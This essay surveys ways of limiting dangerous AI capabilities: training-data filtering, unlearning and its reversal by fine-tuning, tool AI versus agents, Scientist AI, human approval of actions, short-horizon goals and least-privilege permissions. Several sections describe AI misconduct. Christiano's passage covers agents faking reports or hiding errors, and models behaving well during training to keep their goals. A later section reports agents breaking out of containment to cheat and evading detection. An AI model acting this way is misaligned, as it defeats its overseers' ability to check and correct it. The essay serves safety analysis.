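One safeguard, *circuit breaking*, did work on the open-book test. It is extra training that scrambles a model's internal activity whenever it deals with an unwanted subject, so the model fails even when the answer is in its prompt. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstracts, none of their defences worked, alone or together.

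O'Brien and colleagues see a use for this weakness when a company keeps the weights to itself. The company could train a filtered model, keep the missing knowledge in a separate library, and connect the library only for users it trusts. In effect, this turns a capability into an affordance. The company can worry less about what the weights contain, but it has to control who can open the library and whether the model can find the same material elsewhere.

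### Filtering single tokens

The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* discarded millions of harmless documents. Filtering whole documents can also miss a revealing sentence on an otherwise harmless page. For example, GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, learned some basic French from scraps of French quoted in English web pages.

Rathi and Radford (2026) describe a finer method in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, which removes individual tokens and keeps the rest of the page. They tested whether it could remove a model's knowledge of medicine while preserving its knowledge of biology. Medicine was a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and biology is so closely related that an imprecise filter would damage the model's knowledge of both.

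Researchers first have to decide which tokens are medical, and there are billions of them, too many to label by hand. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They had other models describe each feature and pick out the medical ones, and 600 remained after quality checks. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly. The label then spread to any neighbouring token that activated at least one of these features, even weakly, so the whole phrase "insert the catheter" was labelled, not just the last word.

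Labeling the full training set this way would have been far too expensive, so the researchers used the labels they had to train a much smaller classifier. It reads the text in both directions because the words around "virus" can show whether it is a medical term or a computing one. The classifier scored 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of medical tokens it finds with the share of its medical labels that are correct.

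The classifier's labels then go into the training itself. Pretraining works by reducing the model's *loss*, a measure of how bad its predictions are. Token filtering adds a switch *m* to the usual formula:

*L* = −Σ *mₜ* log *p*(*xₜ* | *x₁*, …, *xₜ₋₁*)

Here *xₜ* is the token at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the model gave it. In ordinary training *mₜ* is always 1. In *loss masking*, *mₜ* becomes 0 when the classifier flags a token, so the model isn't trained to predict that token. The model still sees the flagged token when predicting later ones, so it may learn from it indirectly. A stricter version, *removal*, also replaces the flagged token with a blank placeholder. With either method, the model can still learn about a war from the unflagged parts of a news story about an outbreak in a war zone.

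Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering by training models with 521 million parameters, using filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When the two methods reduced performance on medicine equally, token filtering consistently reduced performance on biology less.

### What 7,000 times less computation means

Rathi and Radford measured their largest model's loss on medical articles after token removal. They estimated that an unfiltered model would do equally badly with less than 1/7,000 of the computation they had used to train this 1.8-billion-parameter model. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

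The 7,000-fold figure compares two models trained from scratch. It doesn't measure the effort of restoring the knowledge to a finished model, which is much faster to do by fine-tuning on medical text.

The measure also somewhat overstates how well token filtering works, because masking directly interferes with loss. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this, and they tested the models with exams too. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology, but not noticeably worse in other sciences or the humanities. When the models answered patients' questions in their own words, one token-filtered model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and an AI judge rated the token-filtered models at most about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered one.

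In these experiments, the filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones as model size increased, even though bigger models are better at inferring information missing from their training data. Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. They left viral proteins out of the training data and increased the models from 8 million parameters to 3 billion. The filtered models got 99% of the usual benefit of greater size when predicting the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, but only 36% for viral ones.

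The trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford suggest that a sufficiently capable model could learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful in a prompt. Their largest model and the one in *Deep Ignorance* are both tiny compared with commercial models. I think the results so far modestly support filtering at larger scales, but they don't justify extrapolating very far.

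An older worry was that a model can't refuse to discuss something it doesn't understand. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused both kinds at similar rates. Rathi and Radford argue that refusing only requires telling familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which takes no medical knowledge. But this also means the model is poor at telling one forbidden topic from another.

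### Why unlearning comes undone

A developer has to choose a filter before training starts, but may not discover until training ends that the model contains dangerous knowledge. Unlearning is appealing because it seems to avoid the expense of retraining.

Rathi and Radford compared their filters with a leading unlearning method called RMU. RMU adjusts a trained model's weights so that text on the unwanted subject produces internal activity closer to a random pattern, and it is designed to leave the activity on other text unchanged. Immediately after unlearning, the model seemed to have far less medical knowledge than any of the filtered models. But when they fine-tuned the models on medical text, the RMU model's loss dropped steeply almost at once, while the filtered models improved gradually.

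Other unlearning methods have a similar problem. Casper and colleagues report that developers of new defences often claim they resist fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more. When other researchers attack those defences, the best of them last only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

The usual explanation is that unlearning hides knowledge without removing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of language models, describes safety fine-tuning as often acting like a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. If unlearning works the same way, a few hundred steps are enough to recover the knowledge because an attacker only has to remove the wrapper, whereas a model that never saw the subject has to be taught it. Unlearned knowledge is therefore much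 more like an ability the model refuses to use than one it lacks.

The size of filtering's advantage is less clear. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens of fine-tuning as undoing RMU, undoing loss masking took three times as many, and undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. The last figure is surprisingly low, given that O'Brien and colleagues found document filtering more than ten times as durable as competing methods. The two teams removed different subjects from models of different sizes and measured recovery differently, so the results don't strictly conflict. But they suggest that the durability of document filtering depends a lot on the details.

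Researchers are also trying methods in between, such as steering the unwanted knowledge into a small group of weights during training and then deleting those weights. Maiwald and colleagues note that a single training run can then produce two models, one with the knowledge and one without. *DETER* (2026) explores whether text a filter would remove could instead be used in pretraining to make the model harder to fine-tune on that subject.

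A fragile method can do more harm than no method if people rely on it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that safeguards which are easy to reverse can create unjustified confidence and lead companies to release models they otherwise wouldn't. A model that fails every question about a dangerous subject after unlearning looks safe, especially if nobody has tested whether fine-tuning restores the knowledge.

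### The filter that made little difference

The best-known disappointing result for filtering comes from gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI reused an earlier model's filter for weapons-related content and also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To test the effect of the cut, the researchers compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. They trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals wouldn't distort the scores. They expected o4-mini to know more biology, but it didn't.

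I don't think this is strong evidence against thorough filtering, because removing half of a dataset is very different from removing all of it. Most important facts appear in many places, so a model can still learn most of a subject from half the texts. Similarly, in Rathi and Radford's experiments with deliberately bad labels, when the classifier was fairly accurate, even a small increase in its error rate made filtering much less effective. The comparison was also between two separately developed models, which may have differed in other ways that affected their performance on biology.

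Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". They also suggest, more hopefully, that if halving the biology text did so little harm, an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more of it.

Still, gpt-oss is far more capable than the models in the successful experiments, and it is a real product. It shows that a company can truthfully say it filtered its training data and still have a model that knows as much biology as one would expect. Casper and colleagues think success is sensitive to how the filtering is done, and complain that companies' reports often omit how much data was removed. Without that information, outsiders can learn very little from a company's statement that it filtered a model's data.

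### When attack and defence use the same knowledge

Rathi and Radford could separate medicine from biology partly because the two subjects have different vocabularies. Computer security is much harder to divide. Defenders and attackers look for the same flaws in a network and learn about them from the same articles. A better classifier can't fix this, because the difference is in how readers use the articles.

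Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, with offensive hacking and defensive security as their example. A developer could remove all security material from the training data, but the resulting model would be a poor security assistant and probably a worse programmer, since writing safe code requires knowing what makes code unsafe. The developer could instead remove only the most obviously offensive material, but the model might work out the rest.

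Rathi and Radford agree that filtering is hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses. They suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and giving trusted users a complete one. That makes sense if the danger is a malicious customer, but it helps much less with loss of control, where the danger is the system itself. The more capable, complete model would still exist, and vetting its users doesn't limit what it can do.

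Filtering also seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In their summary of the evidence, Casper and colleagues similarly say that it can work for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for some narrower scientific topics or for simple tendencies such as toxicity.

### From knowledge to general skill

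All of the successes so far involve withholding knowledge of a subject, but most of the abilities an uncontrollable AI would need are not subject knowledge.

Long-horizon planning, the strongest candidate for an indispensable ability, can't be kept out of a model by excluding one category of text. It appears in recipes, military histories, travel guides, crime novels and programmers' discussions of their next release. A filter that removed every text in which somebody works towards a goal would leave very little to train on. Deception is almost as widespread, since a great deal of fiction and history depends on one person knowing something that another doesn't.

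O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering can remove scientific knowledge because that knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. They expect filtering to work less well on tendencies, such as going along with harmful requests, because these need no precise knowledge and a model can acquire them from almost any text. To test this, they examined two small models from another research group, one of which had been trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into helping with harmful requests, and it was easier to steer into harmful behavior with examples in the prompt.

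That experiment concerns a propensity, so it is only indirect evidence about a capability such as planning. But the trouble seems to arise because the propensity's sources are spread throughout the training data, and the same is true of planning. None of these experiments tested whether a general skill can be removed.

Rathi and Radford raise a related problem with their own method. Their classifier finds text *about* medicine, but they want to remove text that makes a model *better* at medicine. The two mostly overlap for a subject like medicine, but might hardly overlap for a general skill. Rathi and Radford suggest estimating how much each piece of text contributes to an ability and filtering by that estimate. I expect this method would find that nearly all text contributes a little to planning.

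*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows mathematically that even a perfect filter can leave a model able to do harmful tasks. Let *D* be the harmful data and Θ the trained weights. If the filter catches everything and the safe data was collected independently, the mutual information *I*(*D*; Θ) is zero, which means that the weights contain no information about which harmful documents were left out. But the model may still be able to do the harmful task, because safe data can teach the same skills.

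Something like this may have happened in the protein models. Although Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins, most of the damage to mutation predictions was in a single family of viruses. Predictions for some other families were almost as good as before, perhaps because the model had learned enough from non-viral proteins.

Filtering might work better for the other two abilities drawn from TakeOverBench's scenarios, AI development and situational awareness. Machine learning has its own literature, so a filter could probably remove much of it. But machine learning also depends on programming and mathematics, which nearly every customer wants a model to know.

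Situational awareness looks to me like a more promising target for filtering. Part of it is factual knowledge of how companies test their models, what a trap for a misbehaving model looks like, and how monitors read a model's written reasoning. Rathi and Radford propose filtering out this material to limit a model's ability to scheme against its developers, and they expect their results to carry over to it. Few customers would miss this knowledge. But the topic is fairly narrow, and filtering has sometimes worked poorly on narrow topics. A clever model may also be able to tell from the prompt alone that it is being tested. And safety researchers who use AI in their work would lose a knowledgeable assistant.

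A filter could be useful even if a model can work out what it was never taught. Rathi and Radford argue that an advanced model would then have to do much of its thinking about the missing subject in its written reasoning, where a monitor is more likely to spot it. A model that already knows the answer may reveal much less in its written reasoning.

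## Building AI without independent action or long-range goals

Developers can't filter planning out of the training text, but they may be able to build a system that never acts on its plans, or one that has no goals of its own. The idea is older than today's language models, but recent versions are much more precise, and one includes a theorem. Meanwhile, AI companies have mostly built agents instead.

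### Four ways to leave agency out

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described *tool AI* in a 2012 essay, which Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes at length. His example was Google Maps, which scores many routes, displays the best one and lets the driver decide whether to follow it. Karnofsky defined a tool as a program that calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given its data, and then summarises the calculation for a person. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Programmers can nearly always separate the two steps, so he thought they could choose to build only the tool. He also saw no reason for a tool to trick anyone, because the step that displays the answer isn't maximising anything.

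A tool in this sense can be a brilliant planner. Karnofsky withheld only the means of carrying out the plan, which is an affordance.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, uses the term "tool" more broadly in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks an AI becomes uncontrollable if it combines autonomy, generality and high intelligence. A system that lacks at least one of these can still be a tool. His lowest-risk examples have only one each. A bidding bot at an auction is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is highly capable. Systems with two of the features are riskier and will take "major efforts to manage". Removing one feature is meant to stop an AI from being inherently unsafe, like a pet tiger in Aguirre's comparison, but the AI could still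 be dangerous, like a chainsaw.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into affordances (the actions available to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. They claim that the dangers of losing control require all three, so removing any one would deal with most of them. Their *Scientist AI* would have no goals, and its only action would be to report how probable something is. In their view, removing goals should be enough by itself, but because agency comes in degrees, they also restrict affordances as a backup, while keeping the intelligence. LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build the system, hopes it can understand the world to any depth without having preferences about how the world turns out.

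The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman propose withholding the least. In late 2022, they argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* for "short-term AI", which would be allowed to act by itself, for instance by driving a car or trading shares. It would lack only goals as long-range as a company's strategy for the next decade.

| Proposal | What it withholds | What it keeps |
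|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool AI | Carrying out the chosen action | Knowledge, search and planning of any kind |
| Aguirre's tool AI | At least one of autonomy, generality and high intelligence | The others, with limits on what the system may do |
| Scientist AI | Goals, and every action except reporting a probability | General intelligence, including an understanding of how agents behave |
| Short-term AI | Goals that take years to pursue and judge | Independent action on tasks with results that people can soon check |

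These proposals would keep a system from using long-range planning, or from having a reason to use it, but none requires the system to be ignorant of it. Scientist AI would even have to understand long-range planning, because it must predict what people and other AIs with long-range plans will do. The proposals therefore leave in place the capability that most of the takeover scenarios require.

### How Scientist AI would work

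Language models learn by imitating people, who have goals, and then from feedback that rewards answers users like. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that either step can give a model goals that nobody specified. They propose changing both the data and the training.

An ordinary model trained on a web page that calls a drug harmless learns to produce similar sentences. In the new dataset, the page would become a record that a certain author, on a certain date, wrote that the drug is harmless. The claim that the drug is harmless would be a separate statement whose truth is unknown, and the system would have to infer how likely it is. Only things like direct measurements, executed computations and proved statements would enter the dataset as facts. A story in which a robot begs people not to switch it off would be evidence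 about what authors write, and the system would have no reason to copy the robot.

Training produces a predictor *Q*, which estimates the probability that a statement *y* is true in a context *x*:

*Q*(*y* | *x*) ≈ *P*ₙ(*y* | *x*)

Here *P*ₙ is what an ideal reasoner with fixed initial assumptions would believe after taking in all *n* items of the dataset. Training never adjusts *Q* based on what happens after someone releases an answer, a property the researchers call *consequence invariance*. If a developer instead rewarded an election-forecasting model whenever its forecast came true, the model could learn to publish forecasts that swing the vote. A predictor that learns only from a fixed dataset never receives that reward.

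The last stage is a guardrail, which uses *Q* to estimate whether releasing an answer would cause a specified harm. It compares the log-odds of harm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), with and without the answer, and withholds the answer if the difference exceeds a threshold. If the probability of harm is 1% without the answer and 2% with it, the difference is about 0.7, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer but a threshold of 1 would not.

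Bengio, Richardson and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous behind this guardrail. The main idea is a counting argument. A single wrong answer rarely causes a catastrophe, so a dangerous predictor would have to make many errors that fit together, such as underestimating the same danger across a wide range of questions. Only a tiny fraction of possible predictors make such coordinated errors, and training does not reward those errors, so it would produce a dangerous predictor only by accident.

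The theorem depends heavily on those assumptions, including that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with, which the researchers support by argument. They also specify what the data preparation must achieve but give no algorithm for it, and distinguishing claims from facts across much of the world's text is very hard. *P*ₙ is also limited by the data, so even a perfectly honest predictor will miss a hazard if the dataset contains too little evidence of it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the argument doesn't by itself cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents that someone builds on top of the predictor.

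Nobody has finished building the full system. LawZero launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, and its AI was still under construction in November 2026, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Canada and Germany have promised up to 300 million dollars between them, according to a LawZero release on PR Newswire. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that about 40 people worked there in July and that their immediate aim was a guardrail other companies could attach to existing models. A LawZero vice-president said that "maybe at the end" there would also be a new model to compete with ChatGPT.

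Building a guardrail is much less ambitious than building an alternative to agents. The 2025 plan was to make the first guardrail by fine-tuning an existing model. This is quicker than training from scratch but loses the main safety advantage, because the existing model has already learned to imitate people. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also say a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so if companies keep building stronger agents, LawZero would need a predictor to match each of them. Guardrails also leave agents in use, monitoring their abilities rather than withholding them.

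### The loop that turns answers into actions

Suppose someone has a model that only answers questions and wants an agent that books flights. A short program is enough:

1. The program writes a prompt containing the goal, the commands available and a record of everything so far, and asks what a competent assistant would do next.
2. The model replies with some text, such as a command to search for flights to Lisbon on 3 May.
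3. The program recognises the command and runs it.
4. The program adds the command and its result to the record.
5. The program goes back to the first step, unless the model has replied that the job is done.

In symbols, if *M* is the model, *g* the goal, *hₜ* the record at step *t*, and *E* the software that runs commands:

*aₜ* = *M*(*g*, *hₜ*), *oₜ* = *E*(*aₜ*), *hₜ₊₁* = *hₜ* followed by *aₜ* and *oₜ*

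The model *M* is the same function at every step. It has no memory between calls, and each call returns one answer to one question. The system as a whole is still an agent, because it picks an action, observes the result *oₜ* and adapts. Its goal, memory and means of acting are all outside the model.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a user could also turn Scientist AI into an agent, perhaps unintentionally, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal and carrying out the answers. Feeding new observations back into the system could even produce situational awareness, which the design otherwise leaves out. Limiting the output to probabilities does little to prevent this, because a program can list several possible actions, query the system for the probability that each would achieve the goal, and carry out the one with the highest probability.

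Agency is easy to restore, which is a serious problem for the premise that a withheld ability stays missing. O'Brien and colleagues needed hundreds of millions of tokens of fine-tuning to restore filtered biology knowledge, but restoring agency takes an afternoon of programming. The programmer needs only an account with the company that runs the model, not the model's weights. Within weeks of OpenAI offering programmers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, someone had connected it to a computer's command line and tried to make it autonomous. GPT-3 was not good enough for this to matter much, but later models were.

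The loop also shows that autonomy is the easiest of Aguirre's three features to add. A loop is enough to make a general and intelligent system autonomous, while making a narrow system general, or a weak one intelligent, can take years of research. Aguirre allows developers to combine components into a composite that is general and highly capable, but only if people can strictly control the result. Ideally they would have a mathematical proof that, for example, the off-switch works. He admits that this is very ambitious, since such proofs currently work for quite short programs and simple properties.

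A core without goals would still be useful. An agent built on it pursues a goal that somebody typed into a prompt, where other people can read it, and the predictor can check each action for harm before the software runs it. That would be a big improvement if the main danger is goals that developers never chose and can't see. It would help much less if someone chooses a bad goal or a user removes the check.

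### What it costs to approve every action

A developer could keep the loop but have a person approve each action, so that the system never acts independently. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to understand and approve each one, approving one day's actions would take about 33 hours. That one agent would need more than four full-time supervisors.

Speeding up the AI hardly helps. If the model needs five seconds per action, it takes up about 83 minutes of the day's work, and making it infinitely fast would shorten the whole job by only 4%. Gwern makes this point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering which implies that the slowest step limits the gain from speeding up the others. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the algorithm can at most double the system's speed.

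An overseer who spent only ten seconds on each action could finish the 1,000 approvals in less than three hours, but probably wouldn't be checking much. Human involvement can even make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where human players use chess programs, human errors increasingly decided games after about 2007, according to Gwern. Some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Approving only risky actions is far more practical. If 5% of the 1,000 actions need approval, review time falls to 100 minutes a day. But then software has to decide which actions are risky, and the agent carries out the other 950 by itself.

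These costs are part of Gwern's first argument against tool AI, which is that agents are worth more. He points out that people want to reach their destination without driving, not just get excellent directions. A company that pays people to carry out a tool's suggestions can save money by having the software do it, and the savings grow as the software improves. Gwern allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow the shift to agents, or even stop it in places, but he expects the pressure to switch to remain.

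As a forecast, this has held up much better than Karnofsky's view that tools "ought to be our default picture" of advanced AI. Companies released agents at a rapidly growing rate in 2025, and by early 2026 the open-source agent OpenClaw and its offshoots had become the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies build agents because their users want them. Even LawZero lists agentic extensions of its predictor among its current research directions. Tools remain useful, though, since plenty of people still use AI only to answer questions.

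### Does choosing its own actions make a system smarter?

Gwern also argues that a tool will be worse than an agent even at answering questions, because a system that chooses what to do can also choose what to learn from and how long to think.

The clearest cases come from statistics, where a system that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose a system has to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within about one degree. If it learns from experiments at random temperatures, it will need about a thousand of them. If it can choose each temperature, it can test the midpoint of the remaining range every time and needs only ten experiments, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. In general, choosing the examples can reduce the number needed from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error.

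AlphaGo is his best-known example from AI. It first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. Playing against itself then made it superhuman, partly because it could explore positions that never appeared in the human games.

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer, so it can do whatever a tool can do and sometimes more. This shows that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, but not how large the gap is or whether an agent with access to the world will limit itself to answering.

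The argument's weak point is its broad notion of an action. Gwern counts as actions a network's choice of which words in a sentence to concentrate on, a training program's choice of the next example, and a robot's choice of where to move its arm. Only the last directly affects anything outside the computer. A developer could permit the other two and still have a tool by Karnofsky's definition. AlphaGo's self-play also took place entirely on a simulated board. A system that never acts on the world can therefore have some of the benefits of agency, though a chemist's assistant that can't run experiments will miss others.

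Barak answers that tools and agents will specialise. He doesn't deny that agents are useful or that companies will build them, but he thinks most of a system's intelligence comes from prediction on a fixed collection of data, which is the most efficient way to turn computation into intelligence. He described GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, as an "intelligence forklift" that took 99.9% of the training computation, plus a light adapter that made it a useful chatbot.

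That was a good description of GPT-3.5, but it fits newer models less well. From late 2024, companies released "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. They train these models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries many approaches and the training reinforces those that earn a reward. The method works especially well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the results. This gives Gwern's view some support, since the models improve by making their own attempts. Much of Barak's position is unaffected, because the attempts start from a model that learned by prediction, and many of them consist only of written reasoning.

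Comparing generations of commercial models can't show how much agency contributes to intelligence, because each generation also has better data and more computation. Scientist AI's consequence invariance rules out reinforcement learning that gives a system preferences about the future state of the world. If further progress comes mainly from that kind of training, a Scientist AI will fall behind the agents it is meant to guard.

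### When the best plan is to build an agent

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool might recommend turning itself into an agent. If someone asks it for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the tool itself, which is intelligent, fast and possibly able to improve. For almost any goal, then, an excellent plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This step need not be explicit. The plan might be a complicated scheme that creates the agent as a side effect, or it might lead people to consult the tool so often that it is effectively in charge.

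This can happen even if the model has no secret wish for freedom. If a website's owner asks how to keep the site running cheaply overnight, the best advice may be to give the model access to the servers.

One commenter on Armstrong's essay objected that a tool told to do some limited thing and stop will stop, and that Google Maps doesn't direct people to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong replied that "suggest a plan and stop" places no limit on what the plan contains. He is right about that, but his argument still depends on the tool searching very widely and recognising itself as something a plan could use. Google Maps does neither, though a modern language model can easily recognise itself in this way, since its training data includes a great deal about language models.

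The worry that a tool would also hide such a plan assumes that the tool chooses how to present its answer based on what works. In *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, a discussion of Karnofsky's proposal, one commenter suggests that a tool would keep the search for an answer separate from the way it presents the answer. Nothing would then favor a misleading presentation for being effective. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose asking for predictions about an imaginary world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. A plan that relied on the AI would fail in that world, so the predictor would give it a low probability of success. However, nobody could use such questions to find good plans that involve AI.

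In practice, programmers and companies turned tools into agents because they saw the advantage themselves, and no tool had to recommend it. Armstrong's argument therefore matters less as a prediction about deceptive tools than as a reason to expect that the correct answer will often be yes when people ask a good tool whether to automate something.

### Short tasks and long aims

If people build agents anyway, the next option is to withhold long-range goals from them. Barak and Edelman argue that this would mean giving up very little.

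Barak and Edelman say that AI could take control from people only if two things are true: somebody builds a powerful AI with long-term goals, and no other kind of AI is powerful in several key fields. They grant the first for the sake of argument and dispute the second. They argue that an AI with long-term goals would face people who have short-term AI to write their software, find weaknesses in their defences and simulate the effects of their decisions. They imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing with a company run entirely by AI, and doubt that the AI-run company would win by much.

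Their main reason is that the world is chaotic. A better weather model greatly improves tomorrow's forecast but hardly improves one for months from now, and they expect the same of business and politics. They cite test scores from the Swedish army's entrance exams as evidence that long-range decisions depend less on raw intelligence. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored about 1.2 above.

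Long tasks are also hard to train for. If every step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, a system completes 10 steps about 60% of the time but 100 steps only 0.6% of the time, so on long tasks it rarely has a success to learn from. Barak and Edelman therefore expected developers to keep training powerful systems on short objectives, and such training doesn't normally reward long-range scheming. For instance, a language model could raise its total score over a long text by repeating "blah", since each "blah" after the first few is very easy to predict. GPT-3 didn't do this, because its training scored each prediction separately, on text that people had written.

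Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, agreed in his reply that AI's comparative advantage would probably lie in short, well-defined tasks. He thought that deliberately keeping systems narrow could significantly delay the most serious problems, though not indefinitely. He gave little weight to the Swedish figures, because a chief executive also needs experience and other kinds of ability, and companies don't always choose the best candidate. His main objection was that training on short tasks can produce long-range aims in two ways that Barak and Edelman had overlooked.

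The first begins with a company that trains an AI to write code and rewards it for results, such as what users report in the first hour. Good code earns the reward, but so does code that fakes the reports or hides errors in the logs. Weeks later the company discovers some of the tampering, labels those cases as failures and trains the AI on them. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that people would later discover, which requires it to consider the following weeks. In that case, the company has lengthened the AI's horizon by trying to fix a short-range problem. Christiano's "wild guess" was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time.

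In the second, an AI happens to acquire a long-term goal during training and is capable enough to see that training would change that goal if it behaved badly, so it behaves well. Many long-term goals would lead to this good behaviour, but only a narrow range of short-term goals would, so training might find one of the long-term goals first. No test of behaviour during training would reveal the difference. He estimated about a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes.

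One reply was that tampering would usually hurt the company that employed the AI, so the company would have every reason to deal with it properly. Barak also proposed dividing the work. One AI would suggest a feature, another would write the code, and a third would test it, each judged by something people can measure, such as how quickly a page loads. He would also separate training from deployment, so that an AI has no stake in the code it writes for actual use. Bengio and colleagues later based their theorem on a similar disinterest. Christiano liked the general approach but compared it to laypeople supervising senior Amazon engineers who care only about looking good today. He thought it might work, depending on how far the AIs' expertise exceeded that of the people judging them.

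By late 2026 each side had some evidence in its favour. The best agents now finish day-long software jobs, but these are still very short compared with a ten-year strategy. Agents have been most useful in programming, which fits Barak and Edelman's preference for AI engineers over AI executives. Nobody has shown that an AI can outplan people over years, and agents haven't been around long enough for anyone to find out.

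The evidence on tampering is worse for them. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents broke out of containment to cheat on their assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. Others coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified, including cyber attacks. The cheating looks a lot like the first stage of Christiano's first mechanism. It shows that an agent can break out of containment for the sake of a short task, though not that any of the agents had aims beyond the task. Withholding only long-range goals therefore doesn't prevent such escapes.

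It also weakens the idea that people with short-term AI could hold their own. Christiano pointed out that if AI becomes better than people at short tasks, people will depend on some AIs to guard against others. If the guards share the faults of the systems they watch, they might join them. Barak and Edelman's defence works only if the short-term systems are trustworthy, which short goals don't guarantee.

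## Limiting what an AI can reach and is allowed to do

A company that doesn't fully trust an agent can still limit what the agent can reach. The company can withhold email access, cut the internet connection, or let the agent read a database but not change it. These steps don't involve retraining the model, and they make sense even if the agent's goals are bad.

The argument for withholding access is that developers can't remove planning from a model without ruining it, but they can limit what it can do. Even an agent that plans brilliantly can do very little with its plans if it can only choose between twelve mail folders.

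### Context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research have turned this idea into a method that companies and governments can apply to one deployment at a time. The method covers the deployment context, then the system's affordances, then its permissions.

An AI system's deployment context is the job it does and the setting in which it does it. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army is much less worrying than one inside the same army's targeting system. The people in charge have to decide whether the context is high-stakes. That depends on whether a malfunction could have severe effects, and on whether the surroundings are so complex, and leave so little time to react, that one failure is likely to set off others. Stix and colleagues give critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as examples. In any context, they want people to work out how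 a failure could spread to connected systems, including those that don't use AI. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the benefits or the safeguards.

Next, the company should ask whether the task needs each affordance. If it does, the company should consider every action the affordance would make possible and what could go wrong with each, then use permissions to block as many harmful actions as it can. It should also allow for the possibility that a more advanced system will persuade a badly informed user to grant it more access.

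Permissions then follow *least privilege*, a well-established rule in computer security that gives each person or program only the access the job requires. A payroll clerk, for example, can see salaries but can't edit the company's website. The company also has to weigh the convenience of a wider permission against the oversight it would lose, since a system allowed to run any code can do a great deal without its user knowing. Stix and colleagues recommend repeating the whole review at set intervals and whenever the risks change.

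Least privilege suits AI well because it doesn't require knowing why a system might do harm. A limit on a clerk's account reduces the damage whether the clerk is dishonest, careless or the victim of a stolen password. A limit on an AI agent's account likewise helps whether the agent has a bad goal, misunderstands an instruction or follows a hostile one hidden in a document.

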